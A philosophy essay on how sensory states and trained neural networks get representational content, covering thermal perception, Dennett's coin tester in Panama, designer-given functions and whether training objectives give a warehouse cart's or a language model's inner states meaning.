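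Both kinds of receptor also respond to changes in temperature. When the skin cools, cold receptors fire rapidly for a short time and then slow down, so their firing rate at a given temperature depends on whether the skin has just been warmer. Some cold receptors also fire again at painfully high temperatures, which may be why a very hot object can feel cold.

Sensitivity also varies across the skin. According to the University of Minnesota's *Thermal sensation*, some areas don't respond to mild warmth or cold at all. Cold begins to hurt at about 10 to 15°C on hairless skin, such as the palm, but at about 18°C on hairy skin. The head and torso are more sensitive to cold than the limbs, though van Westen adds that the differences aren't enormous and vary between people.

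Akins called such a sense "narcissistic" because its signals depend on the body's needs as well as on the stimulus. She also argued that the body keeps adjusting its own receptors. Course slides from UC San Diego give the example of the muscle spindle, a stretch receptor whose response changes as the muscle lengthens or shortens. Akins concluded that sensory states usually aren't about anything, although thoughts can be.

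The brain might still work out the temperature by comparing warm and cold receptors. Akins replied that it would have to know the proportion of each kind in every patch of skin, and it probably doesn't. Later experiments on mice suggest a simpler method. Van Westen reports that Paricio-Montesinos and colleagues (2020) found that mice needed both fibres that warmth activates and fibres that it silences to detect a warming of 1°C in their forepaws. Mice that lacked the main molecule for sensing cold couldn't feel warmth either. A warm stimulus activates one group of fibres and silences the other, while a cool stimulus doesn't, so the brain can tell them apart without knowing the proportions of receptors.

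Something in the brain may therefore covary with warming even though no single receptor does. This weakens Akins's argument considerably, but it explains only how an animal tells warm from cool, not what it is for something to feel *this* cold.

### A copper pipe and a woollen scarf

In *Tye's Representationalism* (2003), Gray looked for a property that the feelings of heat and cold covary with. Suppose a copper pipe and a woollen scarf have been outside on a cold night and are at the same temperature. The pipe feels much colder, because copper conducts heat away from the hand faster than wool does. So the feeling doesn't covary with the temperature of the object. Tye can't reply that the conditions are not optimal, since objects generally differ in how well they conduct heat. The feeling doesn't covary with conductivity either, because the same pipe feels warm when it is full of hot water.

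In 2003 Gray also rejected a more promising candidate, the flow of heat into or out of the body. Heat reaches us from a bath through colliding molecules and from the sun as radiation, and he thought these were too different to share a general property that could cause anything. On Tye's view that disjunctions cause nothing, the feeling of warmth would then have no content. Tye had also said that a simple creature would have no experiences if its receptors responded to several kinds of energy, but our own receptors respond to two and we do feel warmth.

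But energy transfer does seem to be a general property, since both the bath and the sun heat the skin. According to van Westen, Gray himself had concluded by 2013 that the receptors respond to the rate at which the skin exchanges heat with its surroundings. This explains why the pipe feels colder than the scarf, and why a large warm object feels hotter than a small one at the same temperature. Van Westen admits that the second effect is harder to explain if the feeling represents temperature.

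If Tye accepts this answer, the experience of the pipe is accurate, because the hand is losing heat faster. But differences between parts of the body complicate the covariation. If the same rate of heat loss feels colder on the back than on the foot, then equally cold feelings in the two places covary with different rates of loss. For a representationalist, equally cold feelings should represent the same degree of something, and it's not clear what.

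Tye could say instead that the feeling represents the temperature of the skin, which the pipe lowers more than the scarf does. Gray objects that we take smells and tastes to represent things outside the body, so Tye would have to explain why this feeling represents the skin instead. The bursts of firing when the skin cools are also a problem, because they make the signal depend on more than the skin's present temperature.

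Function theories start from what the sense is for. Van Westen thinks it is mainly for keeping the body at a safe temperature, about 36.5 to 37.5°C at its core. A strong response to sudden cooling then warns the body early enough for it to react. He concludes that the sense represents temperature after all, but in a way that suits this purpose. On Millikan's theory, it might be better to say that the sense represents a dangerous loss of heat, since shivering or moving away did good only when such a loss was happening. The pipe would then feel colder because it is more of a threat.

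However, the feeling of cold may not be what regulates the body's temperature. Van Westen describes an experiment by Yahiro and colleagues (2017) on rats with damage to the thalamus, which lies on the pathway for consciously telling warm from cold. These rats still found the comfortable plates among others that were too cold or too warm. If people are similar, the states we feel might get their content from other uses, such as comparing objects by touch. Van Westen doubts that the result extends to more complicated human behaviour, such as deciding to buy ice on a hot day.

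So we can't yet tell from function theories either whether the conscious feeling is supposed to be about the pipe, the skin or the flow of heat between them. If these theories are right, it would help to find out what the brain uses the feeling for and why selection favoured that use, whereas more measurements of what the feeling covaries with wouldn't answer the question.

### Mistakes by a healthy sense

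If the feeling of cold has the function of indicating how cold objects are, a healthy person is wrong about the pipe, the scarf or both whenever she compares them. In 1988 the philosopher Mohan Matthen used the term "normal misperception" for such errors, in which a sense works as it should but gives a false result.

Ganson (2018), in *Sensory malfunctions, limitations, and trade-offs*, argues against theories that treat every sensory error as a departure from normal functioning. Senses involve trade-offs, so a sense can be inaccurate even when it functions normally. For example, an eye that combines the signals of many receptors can work in very dim light, but it loses detail. Two nearby spots may then look like one, although nothing is wrong with the eye.

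A function theorist needn't equate error with malfunction, though this is a good objection to anyone who does. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle surrounded by large circles looks smaller than an equal circle surrounded by small ones. Artiga says that selection favoured our system for judging size because it usually gets sizes right, and that the illusion is a by-product. Each state of the system stands for a certain size, just as each position of a speedometer's pointer stands for a speed. The state can therefore misrepresent this circle's size while the system is working properly. Mendelovici agrees that function theories can explain the illusion, but she doesn't count it as reliable misrepresentation, because the same state represents other circles correctly.

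Tye has more difficulty here. Suppose that someone sees a 13-millimetre circle among large circles, in daylight and with nothing in the way, and it puts her into the state that a 12-millimetre circle on its own would cause. Tye can't exclude the large circles by appeal to the conditions in which our eyes evolved, because our ancestors must often have seen small berries among large leaves. So the state can occur in optimal conditions when the circle isn't 12 millimetres wide, and by his definition it therefore doesn't represent that size. He could exclude all surroundings that make the experience inaccurate, but his definition would then be circular.

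Millikan avoids this problem because her theory requires only some past successes. Dretske's requires reliable indication, but he can restrict the background conditions to those in which earlier versions of the state indicated size and so helped our ancestors. Teleological theories therefore explain errors of this kind better than covariation theories do.

Ganson proposes comparing a normal eye with the "ideal observer" of vision science, which makes the best possible use of the available information in performing a task. We can then say how far even a perfectly healthy eye falls short. But we have to specify the task first. An ideal judge of an object's temperature would allow for copper's high thermal conductivity, while an ideal judge of heat loss would have no reason to. So we can use the comparison to measure an error only once we know what the feeling of cold represents.

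## A vending machine moved to Panama: functions given by designers

We can ask the people who make and use a machine what its states are for, but the feeling of cold is a product of natural selection, so there is no one to ask what it is for. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used a story about a coin tester to argue that the meaning of our own states is no more definite than that of the machine's states.

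### A slug in one country, money in another

Dennett retells the story in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). American engineers build a device that tests coins for a soft-drink machine. When someone inserts a US quarter, the device normally enters a state, Q, and accepts the coin. Sometimes a slug, a worthless metal disc, also puts the device into Q, and sometimes the device rejects a good quarter. We would call both mistakes.

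Suppose discs of a certain kind, K, put the device into state Q as dependably as quarters do. The same physical laws explain both responses, so physics alone doesn't make the response to the discs a mistake. According to Dennett, the device detects quarters, and not quarters or discs of kind K, only because its designers, builders and owners want it to detect quarters. The owners would pay for a more sensitive device if the discs became common, but it is cheaper to put up with them while they are rare.

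Someone then installs the device in Panama, where the quarter-balboa is legal tender. American mints struck the quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters. The coins differ in design and writing but have the same weight, thickness and diameter, so standard vending machines can't distinguish them. Once the device is established there, accepting a quarter-balboa is correct, though it would have been an error in the United States, and accepting a US quarter is now the error, even though nothing inside the device has changed.

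### When the error stops

Suppose the device has a counter that stands at 1,435,792 after ten years in the United States, and nobody resets it. The first quarter-balboa raises the count to 1,435,793. The device has either mistaken this coin for another US quarter or correctly accepted its first quarter-balboa.

If the engineers' intentions settle the question, the machine makes a mistake every time it accepts a quarter-balboa, because nothing that happens in Panama can change what they intended. Dennett rejects this answer. He says the engineers' intentions "count for nothing" if they never imagined that anyone would use the machine on other coins.

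Dennett thinks the meaning of the device's states depends on whether anyone selected it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas. If the new owners chose it for that, its first acceptance is correct, even if they forgot about the counter. If it reached Panama through a shipping error, its first acceptance means nothing. But if people nearby later find that it can tell quarter-balboas from the local slugs and come to rely on it, it becomes a detector of quarter-balboas, even if they never decide that this is its function. He compares them to the people in Darwin's *Origin* who changed their domestic animals by selecting some traits without realising it.

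Larry Wright's analysis of function, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, leads to similar answers. Wright held that a thing has the function of doing Z if Z results from its being there, and it is there because it does Z. He meant this to cover artefacts as well as organs. If the owners chose the device for their drinks machine because it accepts quarter-balboas, accepting them is its function. If it arrived by mistake, it acquires that function when people start keeping it there because it accepts the coins.

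But the analysis counts too many effects as functions. Suppose a man grips an electrified pole and the current prevents him from letting go. His grip lets the current through, and he is still gripping the pole because it does, so the analysis implies that letting the current through is the function of his grip. Wright later required the effect to be good in some sense, which for a drinks machine presumably means good for its owners.

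We could also accept both the builders' and the users' functions. Artiga (2016), in *New Perspectives on Artifactual and Biological Functions*, discusses a theory that distinguishes the functions a thing gets from its designer from those it gets from its users. A cup is for drinking, but it can also serve as a pencil holder. Similarly, accepting a quarter-balboa could be a mistake relative to the device's design and correct relative to its present use. This is sensible for a coin tester but not for experience, because a tomato can't look red to someone relative to one person's purposes and green relative to another's.

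### Original and derived content

Philosophers call content *derived* if it comes from the content of something else, such as a maker's thoughts, and *original* if it doesn't. Dennett expects John Searle, Dretske, Fodor and several others to say that Q has only derived content. On their view, people may use Q to mean something, but Q doesn't really mean anything itself, so derived content couldn't give the machine a mind of its own.

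According to Dennett, Searle also holds that only artefacts have functions, which their creators give them by a special mental act. The machine sent to Panama by mistake is a problem for this view, because its creators never gave it the function of detecting quarter-balboas. Searle could allow users to assign functions too, but the people in Dennett's story may simply have got into the habit of using the machine, without assigning it a function.

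Dretske believes in natural functions, but the coin tester has none. It belongs with gauges in his classification, which Scaruffi summarises in *The Nature of Consciousness*. A gauge's states, unlike the symbols on a map, depend causally on what they indicate, but people still give the gauge its function.

In "Machines and the Mental" (1985), which Beckermann quotes, Dretske also argued that machines lack minds because the meaning of the signs they respond to doesn't explain what they do. Q's physical properties make the device accept a coin, and would do so whatever Q meant. But Dretske said the same of dogs that sniff out marijuana, and his later theory allows animals to have experiences, so this argument can't show that a machine has none. His stronger reason is that conventional functions depend on people's intentions.

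Dennett replies that the functions natural selection gives are no more definite than those the owners give. He imagines zookeepers who rescue some frogs from extinction and feed them by launching pellets past them in a zoo with no flies. Frogs that are better at detecting pellets eat more and leave more offspring, so after a while there has been selection for detecting pellets. Dennett thinks it is a mistake to ask exactly when this happened, and he says the same about the coin tester's change of function.

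He also argues that selection for a new purpose requires some indeterminacy, because selection could not favor some frogs over others if the same things triggered all their eyes. Selection does require the triggers to vary from frog to frog, but each frog's state could still have a definite content.

Millikan accepts much of Dennett's approach but not this conclusion. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, she traces their disagreement to his view that we always interpret a design, whether an engineer's or nature's, by treating it as the product of a mind with purposes. Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, denied that we could say what selection favoured a trait *for* without treating nature this way. If he is right, we always have some freedom in how we read natural functions. The toad case gives his view some support, since selection alone didn't settle what the toad's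 state represents. But neither Millikan's theory nor Neander's requires us to treat nature as a mind.

In another argument, Dennett imagines that you want to see the year 2401, so you have your body frozen inside a giant robot and program the robot to protect you. It has to find energy, avoid danger and deal with other robots for four centuries, and it may end up with projects that do you no good. Dennett says that if the robot's states have only the content you gave them, our states have only derived content too, because we are survival machines for our genes.

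This comparison fails as it stands. Genes have no thoughts, so content that comes from their selection is original, meaning it doesn't derive from anything else's content. But the story does make plausible the weaker claim that a machine made for someone else's purposes could also acquire content through its own interactions with the world.

### What makers pass on

Millikan's account of function covers both hearts and artefacts. "In Defense of Proper Functions" (1989) describes two ways a thing can have the function of doing F. It can be a copy of earlier things that did F, and exist partly because they did F. Or it can have a *derived function*, when something else has the function of getting F done and normally does so by producing things of this sort.

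An engineer's intention can give a device its function. Selection presumably favoured our ability to form intentions because intentions tend to bring about what we intend. When an engineer builds the first coin tester to detect quarters, it has the derived function of detecting quarters before anyone has put in a coin. Later testers of the same model may also get this function by copying, if the factory keeps making them because the earlier ones detected quarters.

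The move to Panama fits this definition less well. Both ways of getting a function depend on a thing's origin, and this device was made in an American factory. Dennett cites Millikan in support of his view about the new owners, but her definition supports it only if we treat the installed device as a new product of the owners' intentions.

The functions of artefacts depend on designers or users, and Artiga describes several other ways in which they differ from the functions of organs. The first telephone already had the function of transmitting sound, whereas on a historical theory the first heart had no function. A stone with a natural hollow can become a mortar, although grinding explains neither its existence nor its shape. An amulet can have the function of protecting people from the evil eye even if no amulet has ever done so.

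Mendelovici complains that tracking theories exclude senses that are always wrong. An amulet built to detect the evil eye suggests an answer. Suppose it buzzes at anyone with blue eyes. If the evil eye doesn't exist, every buzz is a false alarm, but the amulet could still be useful for counting blue-eyed visitors. Makers can therefore give a device a function that allows it to be always wrong yet always useful, but they can do this here only because they already have the concept of an evil eye.

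Artiga points out that a theory of content can't rest on intentions alone. But it could explain content in people by selection and content in machines by people's intentions. This mixed theory works well enough for coin testers but has strange consequences for experience.

### A change of mind at the factory

Suppose a robot meets all of Dretske's and Tye's other conditions for experience, so that only the content of its states is in doubt. When something hot or corrosive touches its arm, it enters a state, H, and pulls the arm away. Its makers wanted H to indicate heat. A chemical company then buys the robot, and its managers decide that H is for indicating acid.

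If users' intentions fix content, and content determines phenomenal character, H would feel different to the robot after the meeting. If the managers changed their minds the next day, the feeling would change back, even if the robot had spent both days in a locked shed. The traveller to Inverted Earth encountered different colours, whereas nothing has changed in the robot or in what affects it.

We could avoid this by counting only the makers' original intentions. But suppose two firms build exactly similar robots, one to detect heat and the other to detect acid. If someone spilled acid on both, one robot would feel acid and the other would mistakenly feel heat. Dretske accepts that physically identical creatures could differ in this way if they had different evolutionary histories, but in that case heat or acid would have affected their ancestors. The robots differ only in what their makers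 intended, and it is hard to believe that intentions which made no difference to how the robots work could affect what they feel.

The mechanic who replaced the dial changed what the speedometer's pointer meant. That is unobjectionable because a speedometer's reading matters only to the people who use it, unlike the feeling of a burn, which matters to whoever has the burn.

### Designers who disagree or don't know

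Suppose two engineers designed the robot together, and one wanted H to indicate heat while the other wanted it to indicate acid. They never noticed the disagreement because the same circuit did both jobs. Neither intended H to indicate *heat or acid*. We could consult the design contract to find out what a thermostat's state was meant to indicate, but it would be absurd to consult it to find out what the robot feels.

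Designers may also know nothing about a machine's inner states. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, tell a story about Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit gave her a score of 550. The network has ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections. Lucie points to 13,483, the output of one of the middle neurons, and asks what it means about her. The bank can tell her that 550 is a credit score but insists that 13,483 doesn't mean anything by itself.

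In the older program SHRDLU, by contrast, the programming determined which feature of simulated blocks the symbol "red" stood for. Terry Winograd developed SHRDLU at MIT in 1968 to follow instructions about the blocks, as Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) describe in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. If phenomenal content came from designers' intentions, a robot whose makers had assigned meanings to its inner states in this way could have experiences, while a robot that coped just as well with its surroundings could have none because nobody had thought about its inner states. That seems a poor reason to deny that the second robot feels anything.

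Dretske's systemic functions help a little, because they cover every final score that SmartCredit could give, just as a speedometer's function covers every position of its pointer. But neuron 13,483 is a step in a calculation, and the designers didn't intend that step to measure any property. Training may have given the neuron a function, but that function wouldn't come from anyone's intention about the neuron.

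### A soprano made to order

Suppose a theatre company needs a soprano, and engineers assemble one molecule by molecule. On a standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, artefacts are objects made intentionally for some purpose, so the soprano seems to be an artefact. When she looks at a tomato, she enters R, the state that red things cause in people with ordinary colour vision.

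If the soprano's states have only the content her makers intended, R represents red in her only if they were thinking about her colour vision. If they thought only about her voice, the tomato doesn't look any way to her. If they did think about colour, her experience of red would derive from their thoughts, and it is hard to make sense of a derived experience. A road sign can get its meaning from us because it is there for us to read, but when a tomato looks red to the soprano, the experience is hers, whatever purpose anyone had for her.

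Dretske says, in a remark that Dennett quotes, that we could create an artefact that acquired original content, but not one that had it when it was created. The soprano would then start out like Swampman. On Dretske's 1995 theory, it isn't clear that she could ever have experiences, because learning gives content only to beliefs. Dennett objects that Dretske ignores past environments that shaped a creature through its engineers' knowledge, even if they produced the same structures. He thinks her ability to respond flexibly to new situations matters more.

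Millikan's definition gives a better answer. If the engineers copied the soprano's visual system from living people because human vision works, her R is a copy of earlier states that helped people see. It therefore has the same function in her as in everyone else, even if her makers never thought about R. Swampman's states have no such function because he resembles Davidson only by coincidence. The engineers' purposes don't affect what R represents, just as a couple's hope that their child will take over the farm doesn't affect how tomatoes look to the child. But Millikan's definition doesn't give the robot's H a function, because H isn't a copy of any earlier state.

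### The coin tester without a designer

Now suppose the coin tester has no designer and came together by chance, like Dretske's whirlwind car. Neither Tye nor Dretske would say that it has experiences, because it has no beliefs or desires for Q to affect. But Q can still have a content under Tye's definition.

Q occurs because of a coin's weight, thickness, diameter or material, not because of the writing on it. So it represents a disc of a certain physical type, whether the device is in the United States or Panama. Accepting a quarter-balboa was never an error, so we no longer have to ask when it stops being one. Accepting a disc of kind K isn't an error either if the disc shares the properties to which the device responds. Nobody's change of mind or ignorance can affect this content, which is an advantage over the mixed theory. But the device's owner would hardly agree that it was right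 every time it accepted a slug.

Tye still has to say which conditions are optimal. If the device stands at a slant, lighter discs might also put it into Q. For a manufactured device, he could say that the engineers designed it to stand upright, but then its content depends partly on their intentions. Without a designer, he can appeal only to the success clause, which requires the device to function well where it is. Swampman functions well if he finds food and avoids accidents. It is much less clear what functioning well would be for a coin tester, because the money it takes benefits only its owner.

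If the device functions well whenever it accepts some discs and rejects others, it functions as well at a slant as upright, and Q doesn't covary with any one type of disc across both positions. If it functions well only when it serves the owner, Q's content again depends on what somebody wants. Tye's account would work better for the robot, even without a designer, because heat and acid can destroy the robot.

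## A network trained to act on camera images: functions given by training objectives

Engineers choose what a neural network is trained to do, but training usually determines its inner states. If training can give a state a function, neuron 13,483 in the bank's network might represent something even though nobody intended it to.

Suppose a network uses camera images to steer a cart through a warehouse. The cart has to reach the far end without hitting any of the red posts on the grey floor. A unit in the middle of the network is highly active when a red post is ahead and hardly active otherwise. Let U be the state in which this unit is highly active. U could represent something red, an obstacle, or nothing at all.

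### How training changes the network

The camera turns the scene into numbers. The network multiplies these by its *parameters*, adds up the results and passes them through several layers. The last layer outputs a steering angle. Before training, the parameters are random, so the cart steers at random.

One way to train the network is by imitation. A person drives the cart while a recorder stores each image together with the angle she chose. The *loss* measures how far the network's angle is from hers, for example as the square of the difference. Suppose that for one image the unit's activity is 2 and a parameter with the value 3 multiplies it, which gives an angle of 6 degrees if we ignore the rest of the network. The driver turned by 10 degrees, so the loss is (6 − 10)² = 16.

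A higher value would have given a smaller loss, so the computer raises the parameter a little, say to 3.8. The same image now produces an angle of 7.6 degrees and a loss of 5.76. More activity in the unit would also have reduced the loss, so the computer adjusts earlier parameters to make the unit respond more strongly to this image. The computer adjusts every parameter in this way, over many thousands of images. This procedure is called *gradient descent*.

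The other way is to use a reward. The cart drives itself and varies its steering slightly at random. It gains a point for reaching the far end and loses one for each collision. The computer then adjusts the parameters to make the turns from better drives more likely and the turns from worse drives less likely. After training, engineers normally keep the parameters fixed, so the cart doesn't learn while in use.

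### Selection without offspring

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe training as a form of artificial selection. Parameters that reduce the loss tend to persist, much as traits that increase fitness do, and their function is whatever they did to reduce it. They note that mutations are random while gradient descent moves towards a lower loss, but they don't think this difference matters, because both processes give a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

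Training may not give the network a selected function. Something has a selected function only if earlier things of the same kind were kept or copied because of what they did, but there is only one network, and it has no offspring. When it learns by imitation, the computer calculates which change would help and makes it without trying alternatives, just as an engineer can calculate the best shape for a wing without selecting it from a population of wings.

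Still, U has the kind of history that function theories require. At each training step, U affected the steering, and the computer strengthened or weakened connections according to that effect. The finished network has U, and uses it as it does, because of U's effects during training. Learning in animals doesn't require offspring either. A dog that learns to sit for biscuits keeps the habit because sitting got it biscuits. Training by reward is closer to the dog's learning than training by imitation is, because the cart tries different turns and their results determine which become more likely.

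Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory treats learning and evolution as two sources of the same sort of function. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies it to trained networks. On Shea's account, a system has the function of producing an outcome if it produces that outcome robustly (in response to different inputs and in different circumstances) and something has *stabilised* the outcome, so that producing it in the past helps to explain why the system still tends to produce it. Natural selection, learning from feedback, and contributing to an organism's survival can each stabilise an outcome. Shea also recognises functions that come from design, but he doesn't use them to explain original content.

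The cart that learned by reward meets both conditions. It reaches the far end from many starting points, and its past arrivals explain why it steers as it does. U then gets its content from how it contributes to this success. U carries information about what is ahead, and the later layers use it to steer the cart safely.

The engineers chose the reward, but U's function doesn't depend on their reasons for choosing it. U would have the same history if they had set the reward by accident or disagreed about its purpose. Similarly, we can explain why someone keeps a habit by the money it earned her, without explaining why money has this effect on people. U differs in this way from the robot's state H, whose meaning could change whenever a manager changed his mind.

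*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a question about how such histories begin. Selection can fix a state's content only if other parts of the system already use the state in an organised way, and teleological theories don't explain how that use arose. In the untrained network, the later layers receive the unit's activity but respond to it at random. Gradient descent then shapes the unit and the layers that use it together, in very small steps. So training can explain how organised use arises, but there may be no step at which the unit began to represent something. This kind of vagueness is familiar, and it is a problem only for those who think that representing is what makes a state feel like something.

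### Red posts and red paper

Suppose that every post in the training warehouse was red and nothing else there was red. A network in which U responds to red things would steer just as well as one in which U responds to upright things, or to things that are *red or upright*. If these networks steer identically, they have the same loss on every training image, so the objective ranks them equally. Which one training produces depends on other factors, such as the random starting parameters and how easily the network can learn to detect each feature from the pixels.

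Suppose that in this cart U responds to red. The cart swerves around a sheet of red paper on the floor but hits a grey post.

Similar things happen to real networks. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described agents that had learned from screen images to play CoinRun, a video game about collecting a coin. During training the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it to the end.

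The red paper plays the same role for the cart as the strip of black card did for the toad. On Neander's theory, U represents red, because training strengthened the unit's response to red things, so the cart represents the paper correctly. On Millikan's theory, U represents an obstacle, because training rewarded swerving only when there was something solid to avoid, so the cart misrepresents the paper. Shea's theory seems to support the same conclusion as Millikan's, since Williams reports that Shea explains the frog's snapping by the flies or food that stabilised it, not by their being small and dark.

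Even if the engineers stored every image and every change to the cart's parameters, Neander and Millikan would still disagree, as they do about the toad.

On Millikan's theory, what U represents may also depend on the training method. A cart that learned by imitation never avoided or hit anything during training. Its loss fell when its angle matched the driver's, so U might represent *the driver would turn here*. In a cart with the same parameters that learned by reward, U might represent something else. A tracking representationalist would then have to say that the two carts could feel different things, if they felt anything.

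### Moves and positions in Othello

Researchers can sometimes tell which of two linked features a network uses, even if the two always occur together in training. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a 2022 experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves in Othello, a two-player game with black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. The researchers never gave the network the rules or showed it a board, but it learned to produce mostly legal moves. Since the moves determine the position on the board, a network state that carries information about one also carries information about the other.

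The researchers trained a *probe*, a separate small network, to work out from the first network's inner activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. This didn't settle whether the first network represented the board, because it could have stored only the list of moves while the probe learned the rules and worked out the position itself. So the researchers edited the network's inner activity, for instance as if a black disc had become white, without changing the list of moves. The network's predictions changed to match the moves allowed on the edited board, even when no legal game could reach that position.

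This is good evidence that the network used its inner states as a record of the board. We could test the cart similarly by showing it red paper and grey posts. We would learn what U responds to and how the later layers use it, but not whether the cart is mistaken about the paper, because that depends on whether content comes from U's causes or from its use.

Another reason to be careful about correlations in networks is that some may be accidental. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) discusses the claim that large networks come to organise their inner states in similar ways because they all approximate the structure of the same reality. The evidence for this claim comes from comparing which inputs different networks treat as similar. Gröger and colleagues (2026) proved that accidental correlations become more numerous as networks grow. When they corrected for this,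 many of the reported similarities disappeared, though some more local ones remained.

Landau and Keren take this result to suggest that the disjunction problem has practical consequences. A researcher who infers content from correlation alone may attribute content to a state that doesn't have it. This warning about measurement is right, but the result is less of a problem for Tye's definition, which requires a state to occur *because* of what it represents and so excludes accidental correlations.

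### What next-word prediction selects for

Philosophers have mostly discussed training objectives for language models, where the difference between imitation and reward also arises. In *pre-training*, a model predicts the next word or part of a word in a text, and gradient descent raises the probability it assigns to the actual continuation. Developers then *fine-tune* the model. In one common method, people compare its answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and these predictions serve as a reward.

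Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" correctly predicts what people write, so it succeeds if its function is to predict text but fails if its function is to give correct answers. Williams thinks pre-training gives a model only the function of predicting text, because pre-training doesn't discourage false continuations that people are likely to write. Fine-tuning can give a model the function of answering correctly, because it discourages false answers for being false.

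Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly argue that feedback on truthfulness gives a model a function that involves the world, so that it misrepresents when its answer doesn't fit the facts. They think a model could have such a function without a camera or a body.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, agrees about pre-training. A model could learn to predict text in an elaborate artificial language whose words referred to nothing, so being good at prediction doesn't show that a model has a function that involves the world. But Grindrod finds it odd that fine-tuning should make the difference between having content and lacking it, because fine-tuning was a fairly marginal procedure and models such as GPT-3 were already impressive without it.

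This objection isn't very strong. How a state gets its function is a separate question from what makes a model impressive, and even a short period of selection can give something a function. The objection is also out of date, since developers now use reinforcement learning (training by reward) extensively on tasks with answers a computer can check, such as mathematical problems.

A more serious worry is that people can reward only what they believe to be true. Someone who hadn't heard about Kraków would prefer the answer "Warsaw". When the people giving feedback are right, the training history fits *true* and *what these people believe* equally well, which is a version of the distality problem. The cart's reward depends on a collision sensor, not on anyone's opinion of its driving. So although the cart can do far less than a language model, it is easier to argue that U is about things in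 the world.

Goldstein and Levinstein defend pre-training by pointing out that representing the world may be a good means of predicting text. For example, a model that represented some physics could predict a physics textbook better. Williams accepts that this is possible. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, a model might start from the true capitals and then introduce likely mistakes. But it might instead use only statistics about which words occur together.

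To find out which, Williams proposes altering a model's inner states so that they fit either the world or the statistics more closely, and seeing which change improves its performance. The two can differ. Canberra is Australia's capital, for example, but people probably write "Sydney" near "Australia" more often. A 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues did part of this. When they pushed a model's inner states away from a city's true latitude and longitude, the model became worse at naming the city's country. But they didn't test whether the model relied on word statistics instead. They also scored answers by whether they were true, although Williams thinks that models with only pre-training should be scored by how probable their answers are.

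The same reasoning applies to the cart that learned by imitation. The driver turned because there were posts, so detecting posts would be a good way to predict her turns. U could therefore represent an obstacle even though the network's overall function was only to match her steering.

### Training images as optimal conditions

Cutter and Tye allow processes "analogous" to natural selection that occur as an individual develops to determine which conditions are optimal. If training is such a process, the optimal conditions for U are those of the *training distribution*, the range of scenes and lighting that the training images came from. We can describe these conditions without mentioning what U represents, so the proposal isn't circular. They also shaped U, which is a reason to prefer them.

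Tye's definition implies that U represents red, including when the network sees the red paper. In training, U occurred exactly when something red was ahead, which was also exactly when a post was ahead. But U wouldn't have occurred if someone had painted the post grey, and it would still have occurred if someone had laid the red post flat. So U occurred because of the colour. This is true for both training methods, since Tye's definition doesn't mention the objective. If the training warehouse had ordinary white lighting, it would be an error for U to occur in response to a white box under a red lamp, just as the woman's experience of the white wall is an error.

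However, real networks rarely do perfectly even on their training images. Suppose that glare on a wet floor produced U in 40 of 20,000 images, with nothing red in view. Then U did not occur *only if* something red was there, and Tye's definition implies that it doesn't represent red. We can't exclude the images in which U was wrong, because that would be circular. Excluding images with a high loss would avoid the circularity, since the loss can be calculated without assuming what U represents, but it might leave in some false alarms. In some of the images with glare, the driver may have turned anyway to avoid a wall, so the loss could still be low.

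Engineers also often change the colours or brightness of training images at random, to make a network more reliable under unusual lighting. These altered images shape the parameters as much as the others do. If red posts look green in some of the altered images, the training distribution contains some of the worst conditions for seeing colour. Tye could say that these images are only exercises and that the cart's proper place is the warehouse. The distinction is sensible, but it seems to depend on what the engineers intended.

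### Three carts with the same parameters

Suppose there are two more carts with the same hardware and the same parameters. Engineers copied the parameters of one of them from a cart that had learned by reward, because that cart drove well. The other got its parameters from a random number generator that happened to produce exactly the same values, and nobody has trained it. All three carts work in the same warehouse, and each swerves when U occurs in response to the red paper. The theories give U the following contents:

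| Account | Trained cart | Copied cart | Chance cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tye, with the success clause | red | red | red, if it functions well there |
| Dretske | red or obstacle | red or obstacle | nothing |
| Neander | red | red | nothing |
| Millikan | obstacle | obstacle | nothing |
| Shea | obstacle | obstacle | nothing so far |

These answers for Tye ignore the problem of errors during training. Dretske's theory leaves two possibilities, as it did for the bacterium's magnets.

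A function theorist can still say that U has a function in the copied cart, even though that cart has never learned anything. U is in the copied cart because it was in the trained cart, and it was in the trained cart because of what it did there. The soprano's R could get its function in the same way. Shea can also count the two carts as members of the same lineage.

The chance cart has no such history. Landau and Keren report that, in Shea's theory, a creature like Swampman can acquire content once it starts to learn from feedback. The chance cart can't learn, because its parameters are fixed. In Shea's theory, contributing to survival also gives functions, but only to organisms, so the cart could avoid posts for ten years without representing anything.

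Now suppose the engineers switch on the training, and the chance cart drives so well that the computer changes nothing. If the cart had started to drive badly, the computer would have corrected it. It isn't obvious whether the training has stabilised U, since U is as it would have been without the training.

In the abstract *Can Swampmodels have Inner Representations?*, Rosa Cao suggests that a trait's function is whatever it is *currently* under selection pressure to do, regardless of its past. In evolution, that pressure depends on how fitness varies with an organism's traits. In a network, the training objective replaces fitness, and gradient descent replaces differences in reproduction. While training continues, the same pressures act on all three carts, so U has the same function in each. Cao hopes this will suit people who can't accept that Swampman represents nothing.

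The difficulty is that engineers usually switch the training off. We can still calculate a working cart's loss, but we could do that for any objective, and its parameters would do well on many. In training conditions, for example, they would do equally well whether the objective was to avoid posts or to avoid red things. For the trained cart we can choose the objective that shaped it, but it is hard to see what could determine the chance cart's objective except somebody's plans. Its owner might scrap it if it kept hitting posts, but that pressure depends on what the owner wants. Animals don't have this problem, because their surroundings go on affecting whether they survive.

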